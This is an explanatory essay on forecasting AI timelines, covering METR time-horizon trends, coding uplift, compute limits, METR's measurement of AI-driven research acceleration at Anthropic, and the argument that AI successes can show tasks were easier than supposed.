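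METR published new measurements on 20 November. It added some open-ended tasks and others that take people much longer than the old ones, and found that certain abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

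A different measure allows a rough update of the starting point. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By its own estimate, the best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to the four months that Kokotajlo uses. Naam's figures also imply a horizon of nearly nine hours for OpenAI's systems in October, converted from the index. Reaching a one-year horizon from there would take 7.8 doublings. At four months each, that gives a date of May 2029, a month earlier than the calculation from May's figure.

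The agreement is less impressive than it looks, since the five-point rule came from the same models that METR had tested. Epoch can extend the index with new benchmarks as models exhaust the old ones, which is an advantage over the time horizon. But a score of 180, say, has no meaning in human terms, so a forecaster who wants to know which score amounts to an Automated Coder has to convert scores back into something like a time horizon.

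### Which errors matter

Errors in the current horizon move the date only a little. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the four-month rate. The doubling time itself changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could also distort the doubling time.

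The choice of success rate also changes the date. If the 50% horizon was 16 hours in May, it would need only seven doublings to reach a working year. A forecaster who thought 50% success was enough would then expect an Automated Coder nine or ten months earlier than one who required 80%. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the January tasks.

Equal doublings of the time horizon may also represent unequal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between two minutes and 30 minutes, and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. So the tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours. That casts doubt on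 trend lines that include 2023 and 2024, when the leading models were progressing through the easier range. The recent gains came on tasks where difficulty rises more steeply, so the finding doesn't show that present progress is an illusion. Whether difficulty levels off again or rises sharply between a week and a year is unknown, because nobody has timed hundreds of people on year-long tasks.

Extrapolation has also underestimated progress. Researchers measured how long a task models can complete without writing out intermediate reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they forecast that this horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* concludes that OpenAI's latest flagship model, released in September, probably already has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes.

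### Trends that bend

METR fits an exponential trend, which appears as a straight line on its chart. In March 2025 it compared the alternatives and found that the exponential matched the data much better than a linear increase in hours or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a definite date. METR also rejected a curve that levels off, because the data showed no slowing and the early part of such a curve gives almost no information about where the ceiling is.

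The AI Futures Project nonetheless gives considerable weight to faster-than-exponential growth, based on two arguments that don't come from the chart. First, a person who can carry out a one-year project probably needs few new skills for a two-year one, because both require planning, noticing mistakes and keeping track of what has already failed. Going from a one-minute task to a two-minute one might require learning more. If so, later doublings should come faster than earlier ones. Second, an AI that was better than people at work of every length should have no limit on its time horizon, and an exponential trend never reaches that point.

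Even a slight bend in the trend changes the date a lot. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. A one-year horizon then arrives in 25 months instead of 37, in June 2028, and infinitely many doublings fit within 40 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the one before, the one-year horizon arrives in February 2031. Ten or so noisy data points aren't enough to rule out either case.

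Even a superhuman AI's 80% horizon could remain finite, which weakens the argument about unlimited horizons. METR grades an AI on whether it succeeds, and doesn't compare its success rate with a person's. People fail at many year-long projects, and a superhuman AI would presumably fail at some too. The argument about planning skills doesn't depend on how METR grades, but it is an intuition about how learning works, and critics reply that longer projects bring problems that shorter ones never do.

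### Coding uplift and revenue

In August the AI Futures Project looked for other measures, partly because its members could not settle this dispute. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also gives the more basic reason that it's unclear how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

The project's favourite alternative is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

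time to target = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a target uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift's excess over 1. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The target matters less here than it does for the time horizon. The project's full model uses a target of 32 instead of 20, which adds less than four months. The current value matters much more, and the evidence for it is poor. A METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thought these were too low because programmers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff's answers in an internal survey in April averaged 4. The same calculation gives May 2029 if the true value in August was 1.2, and September 2027 if it was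 4.

Kokotajlo's doubling time is also partly based on reports from Anthropic's staff, whose estimate of their uplift from AI rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, these figures mean the excess over 1 doubled every two months. He lengthened this to about three and a half months because the newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's long-term trend, and then to five, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower. Employees probably overstate how much AI helps them, but according to the update, this would distort the growth rate only if they now overstate it by more than they used to.

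Revenue is the project's other new anchor, and it avoids the artificial neatness of benchmark tasks. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $10 billion and was still growing tenfold a year. That rate, a doubling every 3.6 months, can't continue for long. Two more years of it would take Anthropic from $65 billion a year in the summer of 2026 to $6.5 trillion, roughly a fifth of US GDP. It is also hard to say how much an AI company would be earning when it could first do without human programmers.

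Uplift, revenue and the time horizon roughly agree, which makes it less likely that the forecast depends on a quirk of METR's tasks. But all three methods could still share a mistake, since each assumes that a fast trend from the past two years will continue.

### Whether any horizon is long enough

Suppose an AI could finish any well-specified programming task, however long, but couldn't tell which tasks were worth doing. Its time horizon on METR's tests would be unlimited, but its owner would still need people to choose its tasks. On this view, choosing any target horizon is a mistake, whether it is one year or a hundred.

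METR's tasks leave out much of what makes jobs difficult. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* reviews the differences from real work that METR itself lists, including automatic scoring, no other people or agents to deal with, few limits on resources and little penalty for a mistake. METR also rated messiness on a scale from 0 to 16. Its longer tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while it thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. In November, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. A score of zero can't be extrapolated, because the models may have just missed the standard or fallen far below it.

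Forecasters who use the time horizon reply that messy work probably follows a similar trend at a lower level. METR found exponential growth in other fields, with very different horizons. If the lag is a constant factor, it delays the date by a fixed number of doublings. Naam calculates that AI completes tasks of about 16 minutes with 80% success inside OpenAI, and that horizons derived from benchmarks are 33 times as long. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate. At that rate, a horizon of 16 minutes in October 2026 would reach one year in January 2031.

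Naam's evidence of slower growth on real tasks suggests that the lag isn't constant. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains figures that support him at one success rate and contradict him at another. Between March and October, the success of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through each month's pair of figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The same curves give an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which is hardly any growth. (Two points a month make for a rough fit, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data.)

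So the agents seem to have become able to do much longer tasks some of the time, without becoming much more reliable on short ones. METR expects horizons at different success rates to grow at similar speeds, as they have on its own tasks, but they apparently didn't on OpenAI's real work. Slow growth in reliability is a serious obstacle for a company that wants to stop employing engineers, but less so if a second agent can check the work cheaply or the company can afford to run many attempts and keep the best.

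The objection is stronger against forecasts of superintelligence than against forecasts of an Automated Coder. People can still decide what an Automated Coder should build, but TED-AI has to match top experts at that judgement too. A trend in tidy tasks can therefore support a date for automated coding, but extending the forecast to superintelligence requires separate evidence about judgement, which METR has only begun to collect.

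### Why the inputs must slow down

All these trends depend on inputs that have also been growing exponentially. Since the early 2010s, companies have increased the computing power they use to train leading models more than fourfold a year. Researchers have also reduced the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. Together these give about twelvefold annual growth in "effective compute", which is computation adjusted for better methods.

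Better chips explain only a small part of the fourfold growth. The computing power of the best chips has risen about 35% a year, so the number of chips in a training run, or the time they run for, has to roughly triple each year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has projected a cost of about $10 billion for a model of the size the trend would produce around 2028. If the cost kept tripling, the equivalent model would cost $90 billion in 2030 and about $800 billion in 2032. If the number of chips tripled each year and each chip used as much electricity as before, a company that fills a one-gigawatt data centre this year would need 27 gigawatts three years later. Power stations and chip factories take years to build.

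Growth in computing would therefore probably slow between 2028 and the early 2030s, even if investors stayed enthusiastic. If spending stopped rising while chips kept improving and researchers kept finding better methods at the same pace, effective compute would grow about fourfold a year instead of twelvefold. If the time horizon follows effective compute, the horizon's doubling time would lengthen from four months to seven. The slowdown could be greater, because researchers need computing power to test new methods.

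Part of the recent pace may also come from a one-time increase in spending on reinforcement learning. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, probably spent about $1 million on reinforcement learning for its R1 model of early 2025. A large company could spend a thousand times as much and still spend only $1 billion, but after that its spending on reinforcement learning could grow no faster than its total budget. Some observers expected growth in the time horizon to return to a slower trend in 2026 or 2027 as a result.

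Some forecasters put most of their probability before about 2030 and little just after it because they expect growth in inputs to slow around then. The faster inputs grow, the more ability increases each year, and the greater the chance of crossing the relevant threshold that year. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 15% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2030, and 4% in each later year, if it has not already arrived. The total chance is then 48% by the end of 2030 but rises by only another 8 percentage points over the following four years.

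The slowdown must come, but its timing is less certain. In early 2025 leading AI companies were earning a little over $10 billion a year. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were earning at an annual rate of $100 billion. If costs triple each year, ten times the income pays for about two more years of growth. Computing power may also matter less than the argument assumes. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

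## How AI that speeds up AI research raises the estimates

If time horizons keep growing at their recent pace, the trend points to an Automated Coder in about mid-2029 and superintelligence between 2030 and 2032. Forecasters who expect superintelligence in 2027 or 2028 think this growth will speed up because AI systems will do a growing share of AI research.

Suppose a milestone is three years away at the old rate of progress. If progress now runs at 1.9 times that rate and stays there, the milestone is 19 months away. If the rate also doubles every year from now on, it is 13 months away. Researchers can try to measure how much the rate has already risen, but it is harder to find out whether it will keep rising, because that depends on how much harder AI research gets as it advances.

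### When acceleration sustains itself

A better AI system helps researchers improve it faster. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the next one takes more work. The acceleration sustains itself only if each improvement speeds up research enough to outweigh the added difficulty of the next.

Forecasters often express this with a number called *r*. It is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total amount of research ever done on it doubles, where efficiency means how much useful work the software does per chip. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that the company's stock of chips is fixed. Each time efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one, but the researchers get through it twice as fast, so

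time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/*r*) / 2

Progress speeds up only if *r* is above 1. If *r* is 1.25, the next doubling needs 1.74 times as much research and takes 13% less time. If the first doubling took six months, the formula would fit infinitely many doublings into just under four years, so it must break down before then. If *r* is 0.8, the next doubling needs 2.4 times as much research and takes 19% longer, so progress continues but keeps slowing down.

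This version overstates the acceleration, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Suppose research depends equally on researchers and computing power for experiments, so doubling the researchers alone makes it only 1.41 times as fast (the square root of two). With an *r* of 1.25, the next doubling still needs 1.74 times as much research, so it takes 23% more time instead of 13% less. Under this assumption, *r* would have to be above 2 to sustain acceleration.

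The research group Forethought examined this obstacle and another, the months it can take to train each new generation of AI. It expects both to slow progress but thinks there are plausible ways around them. Better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips can run more experiments each year and finish a training run sooner. If every doubling of software efficiency also doubled the number of experiments the chips could run, the threshold would go back down to 1. The argument's weakness is that some ideas work in small experiments but fail in large models, so researchers can't do all their testing at small scale.

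Any step that AI can't shorten also limits the speed-up. If a fifth of a research project's time is spent waiting for a training run that can't be shortened, the project can go at most five times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. A loop could therefore satisfy the condition for a while, make research several times faster and then stop accelerating it.

No one has observed *r* for fully automated AI research, which doesn't exist yet. Companies are still buying chips, so progress could be faster than today's even if *r* is too low for a feedback loop on a fixed stock of chips.

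### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct measurement of the loop so far. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, although they give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

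Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, past data on the efficiency of its training methods, and figures for training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. METR also received staff surveys and counts of the code employees had written, and interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. METR then wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative before publication.

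The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's staff then gave their own judgement, which also drew on the evidence that Anthropic removed. Most of those who worked on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. A milestone three years away at the old rate would be about 28 months away at 1.3 times that rate and 12 months away at 3 times.

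METR, which had figures for training compute in many areas, is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's computing power did not cause the speedup. Anthropic did buy more chips, but computing power that grows by the same percentage every year should produce steady progress, so only a rise in that percentage could explain a faster pace. Training compute accounts for about a factor of four in the industry's twelvefold yearly growth in effective compute. If benchmark scores follow effective compute and methods kept improving at the same rate, training compute would have had to grow about 37-fold a year, instead of fourfold, to make progress 1.9 times as fast.

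METR had expected that a large acceleration would need some other input to grow greatly, because research gets harder and depends on computing power. AI's own labour is the most likely such input. METR tentatively guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration and that its share has grown over time. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the faster trend began.

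METR also looked for obstacles that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of chips for experiments, and found no sign of a serious one. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it got more detailed information. A doubling of the pace also doesn't show that *r* is high enough for the loop to sustain itself. AI could double the speed of research by taking over the easier half of the work, and the pace could then level off.

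### How much the doubling depends on which models count

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. This may be because Anthropic's competitors sped up less, or because Anthropic was unusually slow before October 2025, so part of its apparent acceleration was catching up. METR lists the possibly slow early baseline among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

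The estimates also depend heavily on models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. The Indian Express reports that METR's data include three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the technical document published with that model) estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times, and adding newer internal models raised this to 1.9. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more.

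Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out a one-time jump in scores, because they continue the faster trend after Claude Mythos Preview's jump in the spring. He considers it legitimate, looking only at released models, to argue that scores jumped once and otherwise rose at the old rate, though he always doubted it. A single jump might come from one good idea or one unusually large model, and there would be no reason to expect another.

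METR's estimate may also be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and the AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the practical effects of new models. On the other hand, the AECI consists mostly of tasks with checkable answers, and METR is less sure that Anthropic has sped up at all on broader, vaguer tasks.

Anthropic's own figures from the summer roughly agree with METR's, although the public could not see this at the time. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was also just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator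 in the private version, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's models of 15 July may plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for this kind of risk, but agrees that they posed little danger of catastrophe.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish within weeks its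 own analysis of its pace of progress.

### Why faster workers don't mean equally fast progress

Staff at Anthropic report much larger speed-ups than METR found. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people had put little effort into them and because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size and question framing of one of Anthropic's staff surveys, and pointed to its own earlier research on how badly people estimate such speed-ups.

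Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what an earlier claim, smaller than "12 times as productive", would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would have to consider its present situation exactly as good as one in which it had no AI help but every technical employee did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The post concludes that this was very unlikely.

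Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer at the company produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if each line is as good and as concise as before, every standard economic model implies that coding agents made researchers more than twice as productive. In one simple model, for example, research output depends equally on code and on everything else a researcher does, so eight times the code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Others at METR disagree with his modelling, and the assumption that the code is equally good is a strong one when much of it takes almost no effort to write.

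To get from workers to overall progress, a forecaster has to put back the inputs that AI labour doesn't speed up. Suppose, as before, that training compute grows fourfold a year and better methods add a factor of three. Suppose also that AI speeds up only the search for better methods, and that multiplying researchers' productivity by *u* speeds up that search by the square root of *u*, because the number of chips for experiments stays the same. Measured on the scale of doublings, methods contribute 44% of progress and compute 56%, so

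overall pace = 0.56 + 0.44 × √*u*

| Researchers' productivity | Speed of finding better methods | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6.7 times | 2.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.1 times |

On these assumptions, an AI that made every researcher 1.7 times as productive would speed up overall progress by only 13%. Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast would require researchers to be almost seven times as productive. This is why Lifland and colleagues treat a 1.7-fold speedup in progress as a much bigger change than a 1.7-fold gain in employees' productivity.

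The staff's figure of 12 is consistent with METR's figure of about two, though that may be a coincidence. The square root is a guess, and Anthropic's growth rates may differ from the industry's. If AI also helps researchers learn more from each experiment, a smaller gain in productivity would be enough to double the pace of progress. But the table shows that a forecaster can't dismiss METR's figure merely because it is much lower than the staff's, or treat the staff's claim as proof that progress is 12 times as fast.

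### From METR's estimate to 2027

The AI Futures Project's calculations start from the part of the acceleration that AI causes. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI adds about 0.7, which raises the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old one. Lifland and colleagues use that figure, which puts the world about five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

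They then estimated in several ways when a company would have a Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
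| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The research-taste method extrapolates the recent rate of progress, which is already above the historical one, to estimate when AI would choose experiments as well as the best human researchers. It assumes no further speedup, so even a forecaster who rejects the feedback loop could use it to reach a date in 2027, if she accepts METR's measurement and the project's way of placing AI on a scale of human researchers. The method gives two dates, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs.

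Staff self-reports give the latest date. Lifland and colleagues think staff may exaggerate, which would make the true date even later, but they also think the speed-up could grow faster than the exponential they used. The capability-index method gives December 2027 if the staff's reports are accurate. If there was no real automation a year ago and the whole speed-up has come since, it must have grown faster, and the date moves to July.

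Davidson's toy model assumes that AI research can accelerate itself on a fixed stock of chips, which requires *r* to be above its threshold. The other methods leave this open. If the assumption holds, the model gives superintelligence in around a year. A forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance that it holds can't use the model's date as her median. She should give that date 30% of the weight and separately estimate how long superintelligence would take if the assumption fails.

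The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the project's full simulation. Lifland and colleagues had already run it with many different combinations of inputs, and they kept the runs in which AI was speeding up progress in November by as much as METR's estimate implies. These runs reach a SAR sooner than the research-taste line because they include the further acceleration that automation would bring and because they start from more capable systems. In the median run they kept, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026.

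That last detail looks optimistic, because METR's staff found no use for any of the tests that leading models designed for them in November. Most human researchers don't design tests that METR would use either, so the two findings don't quite contradict each other. But a forecaster who doubts that AI had reached the level of an ordinary researcher by September should also doubt the date in February.

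The date moves later when the runs must also match an acceleration of 1.2 times in May. Most of the runs that reach 1.7 in November grew faster in the preceding months than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 would require, so the extra condition removes many of the fastest.

Fewer than 4% of the runs behind even Kokotajlo's August forecast had reached that speed by November, so filtering keeps only the extreme runs. It also treats METR's estimate as a fact. Such a low probability may mean that the model is wrong, but the estimate may be wrong too. Suppose a forecaster gave a 1.7-fold acceleration a 4% chance in August, and thinks METR would report what it did 60% of the time if the acceleration were real and 5% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 12, so her odds rise from 4:96 to 48:96, a one in three chance that the acceleration is real. Someone who started at 25%, because he believed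 what the AI companies had been saying all year, would end at 80%.

People can read the same report and disagree about 2027 without either side making a mistake. Lifland and colleagues also tried to find out why their model had gone wrong by changing its inputs and parts of its structure, but they call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. Without one, it is hard to know whether the surviving runs reached the right speed because their assumptions were correct.

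The six methods are also less independent than they appear in the table, because almost all the recent data come from Anthropic, whether as benchmark scores, survey answers or the company's ratings of its own work. If Anthropic's past year was unusual, most of the dates are too early for the same reason.

### How much of the research AI can do alone

The loop runs as the formulas assume only if AI replaces researchers. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research there mainly by helping people, and that little of the gain comes from work it does entirely on its own, though METR saw some signs that this would soon change. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish says AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself.

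In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly be close to doing all of it by the end of that year.

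The work that people still have to do limits the speed of research, so speed doesn't rise in proportion to the share of tasks that AI does. If the 26% is a share of researchers' time, and Claude did that part instantly but helped with nothing else, researchers would be only 1.35 times as productive, because they would still have to do the other 74% themselves. So most of the speed-up at Anthropic must come from help with the work that people still lead, as METR's interviews suggest. On the same assumptions, researchers would be at most ten times as productive with 90% of their work automated, and a hundred times with 99%. Automating the last few per cent would therefore speed up research more than all the progress so far, but that work is likely to include judgements about which research to pursue, which are the hardest part for AI.

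A forecaster can answer that people would change how they do the remaining work. If AI made experiments almost effortless to set up, a company might run many more of them and rely less on a senior researcher's opinion of which to try. Each advance would then need less human judgement but more chips.

Other companies have published less about their pace. OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher that can make progress on deep learning by March 2028, which is later than most of the dates the AI Futures Project calculated for a SAR. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that in December OpenAI released its base models' perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) over time and suggested using it to track progress across the industry. therandomarchivist's *2027* quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", where RSI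 means recursive self-improvement. None of this gives outsiders a second measurement to compare with METR's.

Ramez Naam doubts that an intelligence explosion has begun, because OpenAI's record of its agents on real research tasks shows only slow gains in reliability. Agents that fail one task in five need someone to find the failures, and that supervision is one of the things that would slow a loop in which AI speeds up AI research. His evidence doesn't refute METR's, because it comes from a different company and measures how well AI does research tasks, while METR measured how quickly new models improve.

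Progress has also sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies can introduce that method only once. If a similar one-time change caused Anthropic's acceleration over the past year, the pace could stay at its new level or fall back. METR's guess that AI causes 80% of the acceleration is meant to exclude such causes, but it is one of the least certain numbers in the chain of estimates.

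Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts most of the argument but thinks the conclusion is too confident. He points out that when progress is close to exponential, small changes in how fast it accelerates produce very different dates, and that past observations are noisy. He also thinks many of the people who changed their forecasts in November were catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months, and he questions whether a few new points on the AECI graph should have moved them so much. He had expected something like METR's result, so he changed his estimate only slightly.

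## How success at a task can show that the task was easy

Time horizons, the AECI and most of the other measures behind these forecasts count tasks that AI has completed. A forecaster who treats a rising count as a sign of approaching superintelligence assumes that the tasks require much of the ability that superintelligence would have. But people often misjudge what a task requires. When an AI completes a task that seemed to require a very capable mind, the AI may be more capable than we thought, or the task may have been easier.

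### The missing update

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, made this argument about language models in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023). He agreed that their impressive behaviour should persuade people that somebody had invented a surprisingly general intelligence. But he thought it should also persuade them that the behaviour required less general intelligence than they had supposed. He called this second conclusion the "missing update", because people tended to raise their opinion of the system without reconsidering how much general intelligence the task required.

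A task is easy in this sense if an AI needs little general ability to do it, even if a person would need a lot. For example, most people struggle to multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads, but a pocket calculator does it easily. People don't take this as a sign that the calculator is highly intelligent, because they know that multiplication requires little of a machine. When a machine does a task that no machine has done before, people don't yet know how much general ability the task requires.

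Benson-Tilsen thinks people skip the update because they judge understanding by how well someone talks, which works well with other people. Someone who talks sensibly about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, almost certainly has a feel for the objects she describes. She can recognise the same structure in a new setting, or change one property of an object and sense which facts about it still hold. He thinks good sentences are not reliable evidence of this kind of understanding in language models, because developers optimise them for tasks that are short, easy to score and rich in examples. Work that takes a long time, is hard to score and rarely leaves a record is a better sign of understanding, but it comes to mind less easily. In a comment under the post, he adds that training a model on tasks people can easily check amounts to training it to fool their sense of how impressive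 it is.

Familiarity also affects how impressive a result seems. Benson-Tilsen considers image generators about as impressive as language models, but thinks people are more impressed by the text because computers had been producing intricate pictures for years.

He also describes the mistake as a failure to look for new explanations. People chose the best explanation they already had, when they should have tried to construct, after the fact, one that would have predicted what language models do. Someone who imagined a talking computer in 2015 might have considered only two possibilities, a simple trick or a mind like ours. Language models plainly aren't a simple trick, so that person concludes that they are minds like ours, without considering a system that has absorbed an enormous amount of human writing and can recombine it, but seldom forms a new concept.

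### An illustration with two unknowns

Bayes' rule can handle this problem if the forecaster considers uncertainty about both the system and the task. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new system has a 10% chance of having high general ability and otherwise has low ability. A task has an 80% chance of requiring high ability and otherwise is easy. A high-ability system always succeeds, while a low-ability system succeeds only if the task is easy. Suppose also that the forecaster's doubts about the system and the task are independent. There are four possible combinations of system and task.

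| System | Task | Probability before the test | Result | Probability after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High ability | Needs high ability | 8% | Succeeds | 29% |
| High ability | Easy | 2% | Succeeds | 7% |
| Low ability | Needs high ability | 72% | Fails | 0% |
| Low ability | Easy | 18% | Succeeds | 64% |

When the system succeeds, the forecaster can rule out the third row. The other three rows add up to 28%, so she divides each of them by 0.28. The probability of high ability rises from 10% to 36%, and the probability that the task was easy rises from 20% to 71%. She should think better of the system, but the most likely explanation is still that it has low ability and the task was easy.

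Someone who misses the update treats the 80% probability that the task requires high ability as if it were 100%. He then assumes that only a system with high ability could have succeeded, so one success raises his probability that the system has high ability from 10% to 100%.

The surer the forecaster was that the task was hard, the more a success should raise her estimate of high ability. In this example, the likelihood ratio is one divided by the probability that the task is easy, so at 20% the ratio is five. If she had given only a 5% chance that the task was easy, the ratio would be 20, and a success would raise the probability of high ability to 69%. If she had given a 50% chance, a success would raise it to only 18%.

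Suppose the same system succeeds at a second task, about which she had the same expectations. If whether one task is easy is independent of whether the other is, a system with low ability would have needed both to be easy, which had a probability of 4%. Her probability that the system has high ability rises to 74%. Her probability that the first task was easy falls from 71% to 41%, because the system is now more likely to be one that would have succeeded even at a hard task.

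But the two tasks may be easy for the same reason, such as training data that contain many worked examples of both. In that case, if the first task was easy, so was the second, and any system that succeeded at the first was bound to succeed at the second. The second success then adds no evidence of high ability, so the probability of high ability stays at 36%.

The value of a second success as evidence depends on whether the tasks could have been easy for the same reason. This holds even though ability comes in degrees and very able systems sometimes fail.

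### Chess, Go, pronouns and conversation

Machines have done several things that people once thought would require general intelligence. Scott Alexander describes some of them in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024), and MIRI has a similar list.

In the 1970s, according to Alexander, scientists sometimes suggested that they would know an AI was truly intelligent if it could beat people at chess. This was a reasonable guess, since people who play chess well have to plan ahead and usually study for years. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through enormous numbers of possible continuations. It could do nothing else. Its designers already knew that its general ability was low, so they didn't need to infer it from its chess. In the illustration, this leaves only the last row of the table, and the probability that the task was easy goes to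 100%.

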